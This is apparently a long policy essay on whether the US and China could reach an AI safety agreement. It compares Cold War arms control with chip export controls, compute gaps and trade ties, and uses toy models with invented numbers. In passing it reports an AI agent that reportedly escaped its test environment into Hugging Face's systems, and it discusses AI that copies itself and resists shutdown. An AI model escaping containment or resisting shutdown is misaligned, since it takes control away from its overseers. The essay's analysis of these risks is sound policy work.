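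The argument's biggest mistake is probably the assumption that AI is about as easy to limit as nuclear tests or missile launchers.

### An illustration with numbers

A small model can show how much difference hostility makes. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a government signs an agreement if:

B − c − w·r > 0

*B* is how much the government thinks the agreement would reduce the danger of catastrophe, and *c* is what it would lose directly from the agreement, such as economic growth. *r* is how much it expects its position to weaken relative to its rival, and *w* is how much weight it puts on that loss. Ideological hostility raises *w* because a government fears falling behind an enemy more than falling behind a friend.

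| Agreement | B | c | r | w | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban between bitter enemies | 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7, so they sign |
| AI limit between bitter enemies | 10 | 3 | 6 | 2 | −5, so they refuse |
| AI limit between milder rivals | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1, so they just about sign |
| AI limit between milder rivals who see half the danger | 5 | 3 | 6 | 1 | −4, so they refuse |

A government is indifferent between signing and refusing when *w*, its concern about its relative position, equals (B − c)/r. That threshold is 9 for the test ban, so the two enemies could have been more than four times as worried about their relative position and still have signed. For the AI limit, the threshold is about 1.2, and it falls to 0.3 if the governments see only half the danger. Lower hostility therefore helps only if both governments believe in the danger and neither would have to give up too large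 a lead.

Both governments could expect an agreement to weaken their relative position, even though one's loss is normally the other's gain. Each might think that it would win the race without an agreement, or that the other would cheat without being caught. Better monitoring would reduce the fear of cheating, but it would not stop both governments from expecting to win.

The value of *B* also depends on what each country would do without an agreement. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its AI safer for its own security, whatever the other does. If the two countries can get most of the safety they need this way, an agreement adds less than the size of the danger suggests. It would matter most for things neither can do alone, such as slowing a race that each is afraid to lose.

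### AI as the prize

The superpowers gave up little by accepting the test ban because they could go on improving their warheads underground. A serious limit on AI would deny the US and China something they badly want, because the AI systems that might cause a catastrophe are also the ones that governments expect to bring economic growth, scientific discoveries and military strength. Sheehan writes that each country views AI as "critical to the contest for supremacy".

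Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have proposed one of the most ambitious limits. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, so that no one builds superintelligence before it is safe. People could keep using current AI, but both governments would give up the next generation of systems for an unknown length of time, so *c* and *r* would both be high.

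In September 2026 the heads of several American AI companies called for a slowdown, and both governments rejected the idea. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry called it "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook". Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy" that would only benefit China. Before Xi's visit to Washington that month, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and afterwards he said he still intended to outpace China.

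The same American administration had stopped describing the rivalry as a struggle between democracy and autocracy, but that didn't make it any more willing to limit AI. In the model's terms, *w* may have fallen somewhat, but Trump did not seem to think the danger was large enough to justify the sacrifice. A different president might put a higher value on *B* and still be more hostile to China.

*w* doesn't depend only on ideology, either. In *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review, Edemilson Paraná describes a "technological security dilemma" in which American restrictions push China to become self-reliant, and China's progress then convinces Washington that it needs more restrictions. Paraná notes that OpenAI has called AI a race that the United States "can and must win". He argues that such language can make speeding up look like the only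 sensible choice. A Chinese state magazine has an interest in blaming American export controls, but the process he describes could happen between any two rivals, including two democracies.

Concern for status can also keep *w* high. In *AI Safety*, a collection of short comments from the think tank CEPA, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) expected little from the September summit. James Lewis thought Xi's main aims were to reassert China's standing as a peer of the United States and to win concessions while giving up little. An AI agreement between equals might serve the first aim, but one that kept China in second place would work against it, even if the agreement made everyone safer.

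Kimmel, a former American diplomat who has studied AI talks with China for the research group GovAI, thinks Beijing may see ambitious proposals as a covert way to contain its rise. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity rather than negotiating from a weaker position. A column carried by Jewish World Review similarly says the hard part is persuading Chinese officials that AI safety isn't another name for holding China back.

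### How far behind is China?

If China won't negotiate from behind, it matters how far behind it is. The answer depends on what people count.

The United States is far ahead of China in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia. They work for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the computers could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside.

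They concluded that the operating part of the site had as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common yardstick. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, had about 14 times as much. The estimate for the Chinese site is highly uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

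The national figures are also very uneven. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. China's main shortage is chips rather than buildings. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) estimate in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that its data centres of all kinds have a capacity of over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. But Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them.

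The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models that anyone can download, including the leading Chinese ones, with the best proprietary models available to the public. For each open model, it identified when a proprietary model first reached the same score on an index of several tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual gap between open and closed models at about four months.

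These comparisons probably make the two countries look more equal than they are. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A government deciding whether to accept a limit would care about the best model its rival has, including any that the public can't use.

A single index can also hide large differences in particular skills. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes published a joint study of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, the previous version (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). The British institute, AISI, estimated that month that the best open models were four to seven months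 behind closed ones on hacking tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this gap had broadly held by December, although open models had become more capable. On three new tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June.

China's models may also fall further behind. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described a new Commerce Department rule and a crackdown by American AI companies on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. One of these is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

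The United States and China have nearly equal models but very unequal computing power, which makes it hard to design a limit that both governments would accept. A freeze on computing power would preserve a large American lead, much as the American proposal of 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union behind in missiles. An equal cap on the size of training runs would require the United States to give up far more than China, as the Soviet Union gave up far more in the INF Treaty. American officials would ask why they should give up the advantage that export controls had given them.

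The United States and China would start closer to parity if they agreed to limit what models can do. But nobody can count a model's abilities the way the United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to count missile silos, and a company can hide its best model on its own computers.

Expectations about who will gain ground can also delay an agreement. If both governments expect China to fall further behind, Beijing has a reason to sign soon and Washington has a reason to wait. If they expect Chinese chips to catch up, Beijing has a reason to wait instead. Reagan and Gorbachev avoided a similar problem by agreeing to have no medium-range missiles, but neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give up AI.

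### Secrecy without a mission

A government can dislike foreign inspectors without wanting to spread its political system. Document No. 9 treated foreign embassies and NGOs as channels for dangerous ideas, and the Party has tightened its control over society since then. Kimmel says China is hesitant to offer the transparency that arms control has traditionally depended on.

Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run in a Chinese data centre could also learn which police forces use the computers, how the censorship works, or where the owner got chips that American law forbids anyone to sell to China. American companies would also object, since Chinese inspectors might learn how to copy their models or discover what they do for the Pentagon. Missile inspections involved a similar trade-off between checking compliance and exposing other secrets. In AI, much of what the Party would want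 to hide concerns how it governs its own people, so even a purely defensive ideology could make *r* larger.

The Party's caution also affects simpler arrangements, such as hotlines. The American and Chinese militaries have an emergency line, the Defense Telephone Link. Kimmel recalls that Lloyd Austin, the American defence secretary, tried to use it to reach his counterpart when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China had also suspended several military, law enforcement and climate talks in 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

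Washington and Moscow used their hotline during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war, when both were still committed to universalist ideologies. A less ideological rivalry doesn't guarantee that both sides will answer a hotline. Beijing has often suspended contacts to show displeasure, and it might do the same with an AI hotline during a quarrel over Taiwan.

### "Core socialist values"

Ideology affects AI most directly through China's rules on what chatbots may say. Since August 2023, China's interim measures on generative AI have required companies to uphold "core socialist values" and have banned content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system or harms national unity. The twelve official values include patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom, and the Party decides what these words mean, as it does with Xi's "common values of humanity".

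A technical standard from 2024 turned these rules into tests. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking its model's answers. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a forbidden list and answer nearly all of those on another list, which covers subjects such as China's political system and culture. A company therefore can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

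The measures apply to services for the public in mainland China and exempt those that Chinese companies offer only abroad. This fits a party that cares more about controlling what its own citizens read than about converting foreigners. But people around the world download Chinese models, which retain some of the training. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did.

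The American government also has views about what AI should say. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. But the order covers only government purchases, and an American company can still sell the public a chatbot that criticises the president.

Kimmel thinks the two countries will never agree on censorship. Sheehan says many parts of China's AI regulation directly conflict with American values on free speech and the state's power over private companies. He adds that Chinese regulators built a system for controlling information, which includes registering and testing models, and have since used it to regulate companion chatbots and AI agents. This has given China practical experience that may be useful for safety, and Sheehan thinks Americans could learn from it without copying the censorship.

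Chinese officials often worry about different dangers from those American AI researchers emphasise. Lee describes the American debate as safety versus speed, and the Chinese debate as control versus speed. Her main evidence is an essay by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published in September 2026. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political security. He warned that hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. His remedies included stronger Party leadership and tighter control of online information, but he did not suggest slowing development.

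These priorities also affect companies. According to Lee, a Chinese developer usually has more to fear from breaking a rule on politically sensitive content than from crossing some future threshold of dangerous capability. A company that assigns its limited staff to passing political tests has fewer people to work on preventing a catastrophe.

Still, the two countries could agree on loss of control even if they disagree over values. Disputes about values concern what an AI system should say when it is obeying someone, whereas a system that is out of control no longer obeys anyone, including the Party. A government so afraid of losing control of information has good reason to fear an AI system that copies itself onto other computers and resists shutdown. Emily Otto, one of the CEPA contributors, sees this as common ground even though the two countries define safety differently.

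Chinese institutions seem to take the danger seriously. Lee reports that the latest AI governance framework from China's internet regulator recognises the risks of losing control of AI and of people using it to make biological weapons. The column carried by Jewish World Review cites research by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, which found that the number of Chinese papers published each month on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. But Lee thinks the researchers who focus on these dangers have far less authority than the security and industrial agencies.

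Shared words can also hide the disagreement over values. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise to make AI *anquan* could cover anything from preventing a pandemic to protecting the Party's rule. Xi has called for AI to remain under "human control", and Lee asks whose control he means. Negotiators could avoid some of this confusion by naming specific behaviour, such as evading shutdown or helping someone design a pathogen, instead of promising safe AI in general.

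### Xiao's and Singer's replies

Two specialists argued in Foreign Policy shortly before the September summit that the US and Chinese governments could make progress without first trusting each other. Xiao Qian, the deputy head of a security research centre at Beijing's Tsinghua University, accepts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that talks won't end the competition, and divides the shared dangers into three groups.

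She thinks misuse by terrorists and criminals offers the clearest chance of early cooperation. The two governments could identify types of critical infrastructure that deserve protection from AI-enabled cyberattacks and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. For malfunctions in advanced AI, she proposes a technical working group to compare methods of testing and incident reporting. She thinks the last category of risk, wider effects on society such as harm to children and lost jobs, may be the least politically sensitive.

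Xiao is particularly worried that one government could mistake an AI accident for an attack. A faulty warning or an unintended cyber operation would leave officials little time to work out what had happened. She suggests that the relevant agencies name emergency contact points, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system.

She gives an example of why this might be useful. In 2026, during a test, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. That incident required no government agreement, but one in which an American agent broke into a Chinese power company would be much harder to manage.

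Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment replied to Xiao eight days later and agreed with much of her case. In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) proposes narrow agreements on preventing extreme risks, managing crises and developing verification tools. He rejects both full treaties and the view that talks are useless until China is desperate.

Governments have avoided technical exchanges because these might reveal something that helps a rival. Singer proposes comparing general approaches and keeping the details secret. For example, American and Chinese experts could discuss how to test more models for more dangers, or how to stop AI agents from leaving their test environments. They would not share the exact methods they use to make a model behave dangerously or to get around its safeguards. American experts could also explain how they decided who should have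 access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, without explaining how Anthropic built it.

In the model's terms, Xiao and Singer propose agreements with a very small *r*. Suppose an exchange of incident reports has a *B* of only 2, with *c* and *r* both at 0.5. With *w* at 2, the result is still 0.5, so even bitter enemies would sign it. This is a good answer to people who think hostility rules out all cooperation. It also means the cooperation they describe doesn't depend much on whether the rivalry is ideological. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* similarly bases its case on the few outcomes that would be catastrophic for everyone, and predicts that the fight over chips and capability will continue.

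Xiao and the Carnegie specialists disagree about what should happen outside the talks. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, and to stop treating every development in AI as part of the rivalry. In May, a Carnegie Endowment commentary said Washington should reject any deal to relax chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Sheehan would walk away from the talks if Chinese officials wanted only looser chip controls, because he thinks a country that improves safety only as a concession will do it half-heartedly. The new Commerce Department rule came in November, the month by which the two governments had promised to hold their next AI meeting, so Washington does not seem to have taken Xiao's advice.

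People who have negotiated with China are less hopeful about talks than people who work on AI safety. Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate the chance of productive talks on twelve topics. The former officials put it above even for only two: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. The sample is too small to represent either profession, and Kimmel found the participants mainly through his own contacts. But the difference is believable, because the former officials had seen earlier talks fail, often over Taiwan or another dispute unrelated to the topic.

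Singer hopes that small agreements will build enough understanding and trust for larger ones, and that better verification tools will make future promises more credible. Something like this happened in the Cold War, but slowly. Nine years passed between the hotline and the first limits on missile launchers, and another fifteen before Moscow accepted American inspectors at its missile bases. AI companies, by contrast, release new models every few months. Sheehan acknowledges that his own modest approach may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and that both countries would then have to adapt quickly.

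## How does economic interdependence change the prospects of an AI agreement?

The United States and the Soviet Union hardly traded with each other when they made their arms agreements. The United States and China trade so much that either can stop production lines in the other, which lets both governments reward and punish each other in ways that Kennedy and Khrushchev could not. Whether this helps an AI agreement depends largely on computer chips, which American companies lead in designing and China is learning to make for itself.

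### How much the rivals trade

In 1979, American trade with the Soviet Union was at or near its peak as a share of all American trade, and most of it was American grain. The table compares that year with recent trade with China, counting goods only.

| Partner and period | US imports | US exports | Total | Share of US goods trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1979 | $0.9 billion | $3.6 billion | $4.5 billion | About 1.1% |
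| China, 2024 | $439 billion | $143 billion | $582 billion | 10.9% |
| China, 2025 | $308 billion | $106 billion | $415 billion | 7.4% |
| China, April–June 2026 | $72 billion | $31 billion | $103 billion | About 6.5% |

The shares for 2024 and 2025 use the totals in the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, Annual Revision* (2026). TrendForce's *United States* (2026) reports the official import figure for the second quarter of 2026. TrendForce attributes that quarter's strong exports to demand for computer chips and energy, and to companies stocking up in case tariffs rose.

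Adjusted for inflation, American trade with China in 2024 was about 30 times as large as trade with the Soviet Union in 1979. It then fell by more than a quarter in one year. In July 2026 the American goods deficit with China was $15.2 billion, smaller than the deficits with Mexico, Vietnam and Taiwan, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026). Even after trade with China fell, its share of American trade was about six times the Soviet Union's peak share.

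### The Western embargo

Trade with the Soviet Union was small partly because Western governments restricted it. From 1950 they coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. The members kept lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses, and each needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to a communist country. For several years the list for China was longer than the one for the Soviet Union.

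CoCom was not based on a treaty, and its members often disagreed. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba secretly sold the Soviet navy machines for making quieter submarine propellers. CoCom also made exceptions, including one relevant to AI. In 1971 Washington let Britain sell two powerful computers to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov, on condition that Western staff could check how the institute used them.

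Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union did not depend on trade, and it went ahead despite the embargo. Nixon and Brezhnev agreed to expand trade in 1972, a few months after they signed SALT I. Congress then refused to give the Soviet Union normal tariffs unless it let more people emigrate, and Moscow cancelled the trade agreement in January 1975. SALT I stayed in force, and the two governments kept negotiating its successor. Rivals therefore do not need to trade much to cooperate against a shared catastrophe, though trade might still make cooperation easier or harder.

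No equivalent of CoCom now restricts sales to China, so Washington has had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan separately to limit sales of chipmaking machines. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that senators want to compel such allies to match American restrictions.

### Measuring a divided world economy

Trade between two countries can fall for reasons other than geopolitics, such as a recession in one of them. In *Changing Global Linkages*, an International Monetary Fund study, Gopinath, Gourinchas and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of geopolitics. Based on votes at the United Nations, they put the quarter of countries that voted most like the United States in one bloc and the quarter that voted most like China in another, and counted the rest as nonaligned.

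They then used a gravity model, the standard way of explaining how much two countries trade. Theirs allowed for everything permanent about each pair, such as distance and language, and for anything that changed a country's trade with all its partners at once, such as a recession or a general tariff. What remained was the change in trade between blocs after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, compared with the change within blocs. The model gives this as a coefficient, *β*, which converts to a percentage:

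change = (e^β − 1) × 100

From early 2022 to September 2023, *β* was −0.124, a fall of about 12 per cent. For the Cold War, with blocs drawn along the East–West divide, it was −1.11, a fall of about 67 per cent. After the invasion of Ukraine, new investment projects between blocs also fell by about 20 per cent relative to those within blocs.

The recent estimate doesn't really measure the US–China rivalry. Part of the fall came from the collapse of Russia's trade with Europe, and the result held when Gopinath and colleagues excluded the United States and China. When they defined the blocs more narrowly, the estimate was about the same size but too imprecise to rule out zero change.

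The contrast with the Cold War may also be partly because so little time has passed since 2022. Trade between the Cold War blocs took at least five years to fall significantly and more than a decade to reach its lowest point, so the first years after 2022 look much like the first years after 1947. But separation would now cost far more, because world trade in goods has grown from 12 per cent of world output at the start of the Cold War to about 44 per cent in 2019–23.

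The study's data end before the 2025 tariffs, and bilateral trade figures alone are not enough to update its estimate. But the direct trade link between the United States and China has clearly weakened. China supplied 22 per cent of American goods imports in 2017, 14 per cent in 2023, 9 per cent in 2025 and roughly 8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026.

Some of this trade now passes through third countries. Gopinath and colleagues found that the nonaligned countries that gained most in the American market were also buying more from China and receiving more Chinese investment. They found no such "connector" countries in the 1950s. Fortune (2026) reported that the American goods deficit with Vietnam rose by 44 per cent in 2025 to $178 billion, which fits this pattern. The deficit with Taiwan doubled to $147 billion, but much of that was probably servers for American AI data centres rather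 than rerouted Chinese goods. An American company that buys from Vietnam instead of China may still depend on Chinese parts and be less aware of it.

### Tariffs, rare earths and a truce

In 2025 both governments tried to use this dependence to pressure each other. As the tariff war escalated that April, China began requiring export licences for several rare earths. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, and some carmakers outside China had to stop production within weeks. In May the two governments agreed to cut most of the new tariffs.

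The quarrel resumed in September, when Washington extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its blacklists. On 9 October China widened its rare-earth controls so that they could apply to goods made in other countries with tiny amounts of Chinese material. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, and each government suspended its new controls for a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. China also agreed to issue general licences so that American companies could buy rare earths and other minerals it had restricted since 2023.

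The trade truce was due to end in November 2026. Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026) reports that China will keep an extra 24 per cent tariff suspended until 10 January 2027 and continue to charge an extra 10 per cent. Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (2026) reports that Washington also extended its suspensions. Neither government could promise much beyond that. American courts had ruled many of Trump's tariffs invalid, and Global Times' *China extends suspension of 24% additional tariff on US imports* (2026) says Beijing was watching to see what tariffs would replace them.

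The US and Chinese governments have planned to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of each other's non-sensitive goods through a new "Board of Trade". That is about a tenth of what the United States imported from China in 2025, and more than a quarter of what it exported there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the American aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). De-risking means cutting only the economic ties that create dangerous dependence on a rival, rather than cutting ties in general. Trump and Xi did not complete the tariff cuts when they met in Shenzhen, and left them for a meeting in Miami in December.

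### Does trade restrain rivals or arm them?

According to an old argument, trade makes conflict less likely because both sides would lose by it. The British writer Norman Angell made it famous in *The Great Illusion*, which argued that conquest was no longer profitable in a world of shared finance and commerce. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war a few years later. Angell had correctly said that such a war would be ruinous, but the governments fought it anyway.

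The political scientist Dale Copeland has proposed a better version, in which the effect depends on how much trade a government expects in the future. A country that depends on imports has good reason to keep the peace while it thinks they will continue. If it expects to lose them, the same dependence can push it towards war. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off sales in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. By this standard, a truce that both governments renew for two months at a time is not very reassuring.

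Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman made the opposite case in their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*. They pointed out that global networks usually run through a few hubs, and that a government with legal power over a hub can use it to coerce others, which they called weaponised interdependence. The government can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out of it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example was SWIFT, the messaging service banks use for international payments. The US Treasury searched SWIFT's records for terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 Western governments had SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks.

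Both theories can be true of the same trade. Root (2026) writes in *The Framework for a Disciplined U.S.-China Rivalry* that commerce "raises the price of escalation" while giving each government more ways to hurt the other. The events of 2025 fit this well. Each government attacked the other's supply chains, and the damage then led them to a truce.

The truce may even have protected some dangerous trade. In November 2026 American officials were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company they suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. If so, fear of losing the truce made the American government slower to restrict the technology it most wanted to control. Such restraint helps trade but doesn't in itself make AI safer.

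### Trade as a penalty for cheating

Interdependence could help an AI agreement more directly if cheating meant losing valuable trade. Coe and Vaynman's condition for a deal compares the expected loss from cheating with the expected gain. If *T* stands for the trade that a cheat would also lose, the condition becomes:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)](S + T) ≥ δλG − k

The other symbols have the same meanings as before, and the numbers below are invented. The chance that cheating succeeds (*λ*) is 0.5, the value of the deal itself (*S*) is 10, the gain from successful cheating (*G*) is 20 and the cost of cheating (*k*) is 1. With *δ* treated as 1, the expected gain from cheating is always 9.

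| Monitoring (*τ*) | Trade at stake (*T*) | Expected loss from cheating | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.2) | None (0) | 6.0 | No |
| Weak (0.2) | A lot (6) | 9.6 | Yes |
| Good (0.7) | None (0) | 8.5 | No |
| Good (0.7) | A little (2) | 10.2 | Yes |

Trade can partly make up for weak monitoring. This could be valuable for AI, where monitoring is likely to be difficult. The United States and the Soviet Union had little trade to use in this way.

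*T* matters, however, only if a government would lose the trade by cheating and keep it by complying. If Beijing expects Washington to restrict chips whatever it does, the threat of restrictions gives it no reason to keep a promise about AI. Beijing has grounds to expect this, because Washington issued new chip restrictions a week after both governments extended their truce and two days before the leaders' summit in Shenzhen began.

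The threat to cut off trade also has to be believable, and carrying it out hurts the country that does it. In 2025 Washington gave way on tariffs partly because American factories needed Chinese magnets. A government might also decide that an advance in AI is worth more than any amount of trade, or that the advance would make later sanctions easier to withstand. Economic penalties are therefore probably more useful for enforcing modest agreements, where the temptation to cheat is smaller, than for stopping a race to superintelligence.

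### Four years of chip controls

American controls on AI chips began in earnest in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences to send the most advanced chips, or the machines for making them, to China. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes how BIS tightened the rules a year later to close such loopholes. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that from November 2023 companies headquartered in China needed a licence even for chips they meant to use in other countries.

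In its last week, the Biden administration issued a much broader "AI Diffusion Rule", which sorted countries into groups with different access to American chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential "that the world's AI runs on American rails". The rule was an attempt to create a hub of the kind Farrell and Newman describe. The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security complained that the rule burdened companies and offended countries given "second-tier" status.

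In January 2026 the administration loosened the controls on China itself. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials stopped refusing licences by default for Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip a generation behind the company's best, and began judging each application separately. For each type of chip, an exporter can send China at most half the number it has shipped to American customers. A laboratory in the United States has to test samples from each shipment. The buyer has to screen its customers, and the exporter has to list any remote users from China and several other countries.

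Under the rule, officials would still refuse a licence by default if a Chinese company wanted the same chip for a data centre in Malaysia. But Chinese companies could rent American chips that someone else owned there, because the controls applied to shipping chips, not to using them over the internet.

On 16 November 2026 the bureau moved to stop this. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that suppliers now need a licence for any large data centre, anywhere in the world, that serves companies with headquarters in China. The threshold for "large" is total processing performance equal to roughly 760 H200s, far fewer than companies use to train a leading model. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt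 if they file monthly reports.

These reversals make chips a poor bargaining tool. Chinese companies could buy H200s in 2026, but they could not know whether Washington would allow the next chip, or spare parts for the chips they already had. A company planning a data centre to run for five years might reasonably prefer a worse chip from Huawei.

### Could chips make an agreement checkable?

Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show what the computers in a data centre are doing. Many proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement therefore start with the chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of them for weeks or months, and very few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces most of the world's best AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. If the United States and China both bought chips from this supply chain,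 inspectors could use its records to work out how many chips there should be and look for any that were missing.

A chip could also help prove where it is. A computer at a known place would send the chip a message, and the chip would sign a reply with a secret key built into it. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds would show that the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. One of the bills before the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure nobody diverts them, according to Tang. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit also proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they were training, so that inspectors could later check whether the owner had described the work honestly.

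The Megaspeed case shows why counting chips at the factory would not be enough. Singapore's government said servers exported to Malaysia might have gone on to another destination, contrary to what the exporter had declared. Location checks would make such diversion harder, but an owner could disconnect a chip from the internet, and inspectors would then know only that it had stopped responding.

The larger difficulty is that tools for checking an agreement look the same as tools for spying or coercion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had hidden features for tracking it or shutting it down. Nvidia denied that it did. American politicians had been calling for chip tracking to enforce export controls on China. From Beijing's perspective, a chip that reports its location to an American company is a good example of the panopticon effect.

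American controls also check only one side. The testing laboratory that the January rule requires must be headquartered in the United States, and data centres report their customers to American officials. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States, so in an agreement China would want to count America's chips as well, but the present system would not let it do so.

Still, the January rule shows that trade can secure some openness. To get H200s, a Chinese buyer has to accept checks on its security and customers that it would never accept from a foreign inspector without getting something in return. The sale of British computers to Serpukhov worked in a similar way. But the arrangement works only while China wants the chips, and in November Bessent said there had been "a paucity of orders" for H200s as China built its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military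 AI decisions should involve humans* (2026).

Critics of the export controls are partly right that they taught China not to rely on American chips. The controls made China's effort to build its own AI chips more urgent, and they gave Chinese companies that would have preferred Nvidia a strong reason to support it. But Beijing would have made the effort anyway. It announced its "Made in China 2025" programme in 2015, seven years before the main controls, and Gopinath and colleagues note that the programme aimed to raise the domestic content of important components and materials to 70 per cent within a decade.

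Controls on chipmaking machines differ from controls on chips because they make it hard for China to produce enough good chips of its own. Huawei's output is still a small fraction of Nvidia's. Withholding the machines while selling the chips would probably keep China dependent on American chips the longest, and American policy came close to this in early 2026. Beijing understands the purpose of such a policy, which may be one reason for the shortage of chip orders.

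Verification would still be possible if China made its own chips. Only a few factories in China can produce them, and inspectors could count chips leaving a factory much as American inspectors watched the gate of a Soviet missile plant under the INF Treaty. But China would have to admit foreigners to some of its most sensitive industrial sites. With a shared supply chain, the two governments could do some of the counting outside China, using records kept in Taiwan and the Netherlands, which is politically much easier. As China makes more of its own chips each year, less of the counting can be done abroad.

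### Companies that sell to everyone

Private companies built many of the American missiles that arms control limited, but the US government was their only customer. Soviet weapons designers could not rent time on an American laboratory's computers. AI companies develop their models mostly with private money and sell them to many customers. Other companies make the chips and have their own incentive to sell as many as possible.

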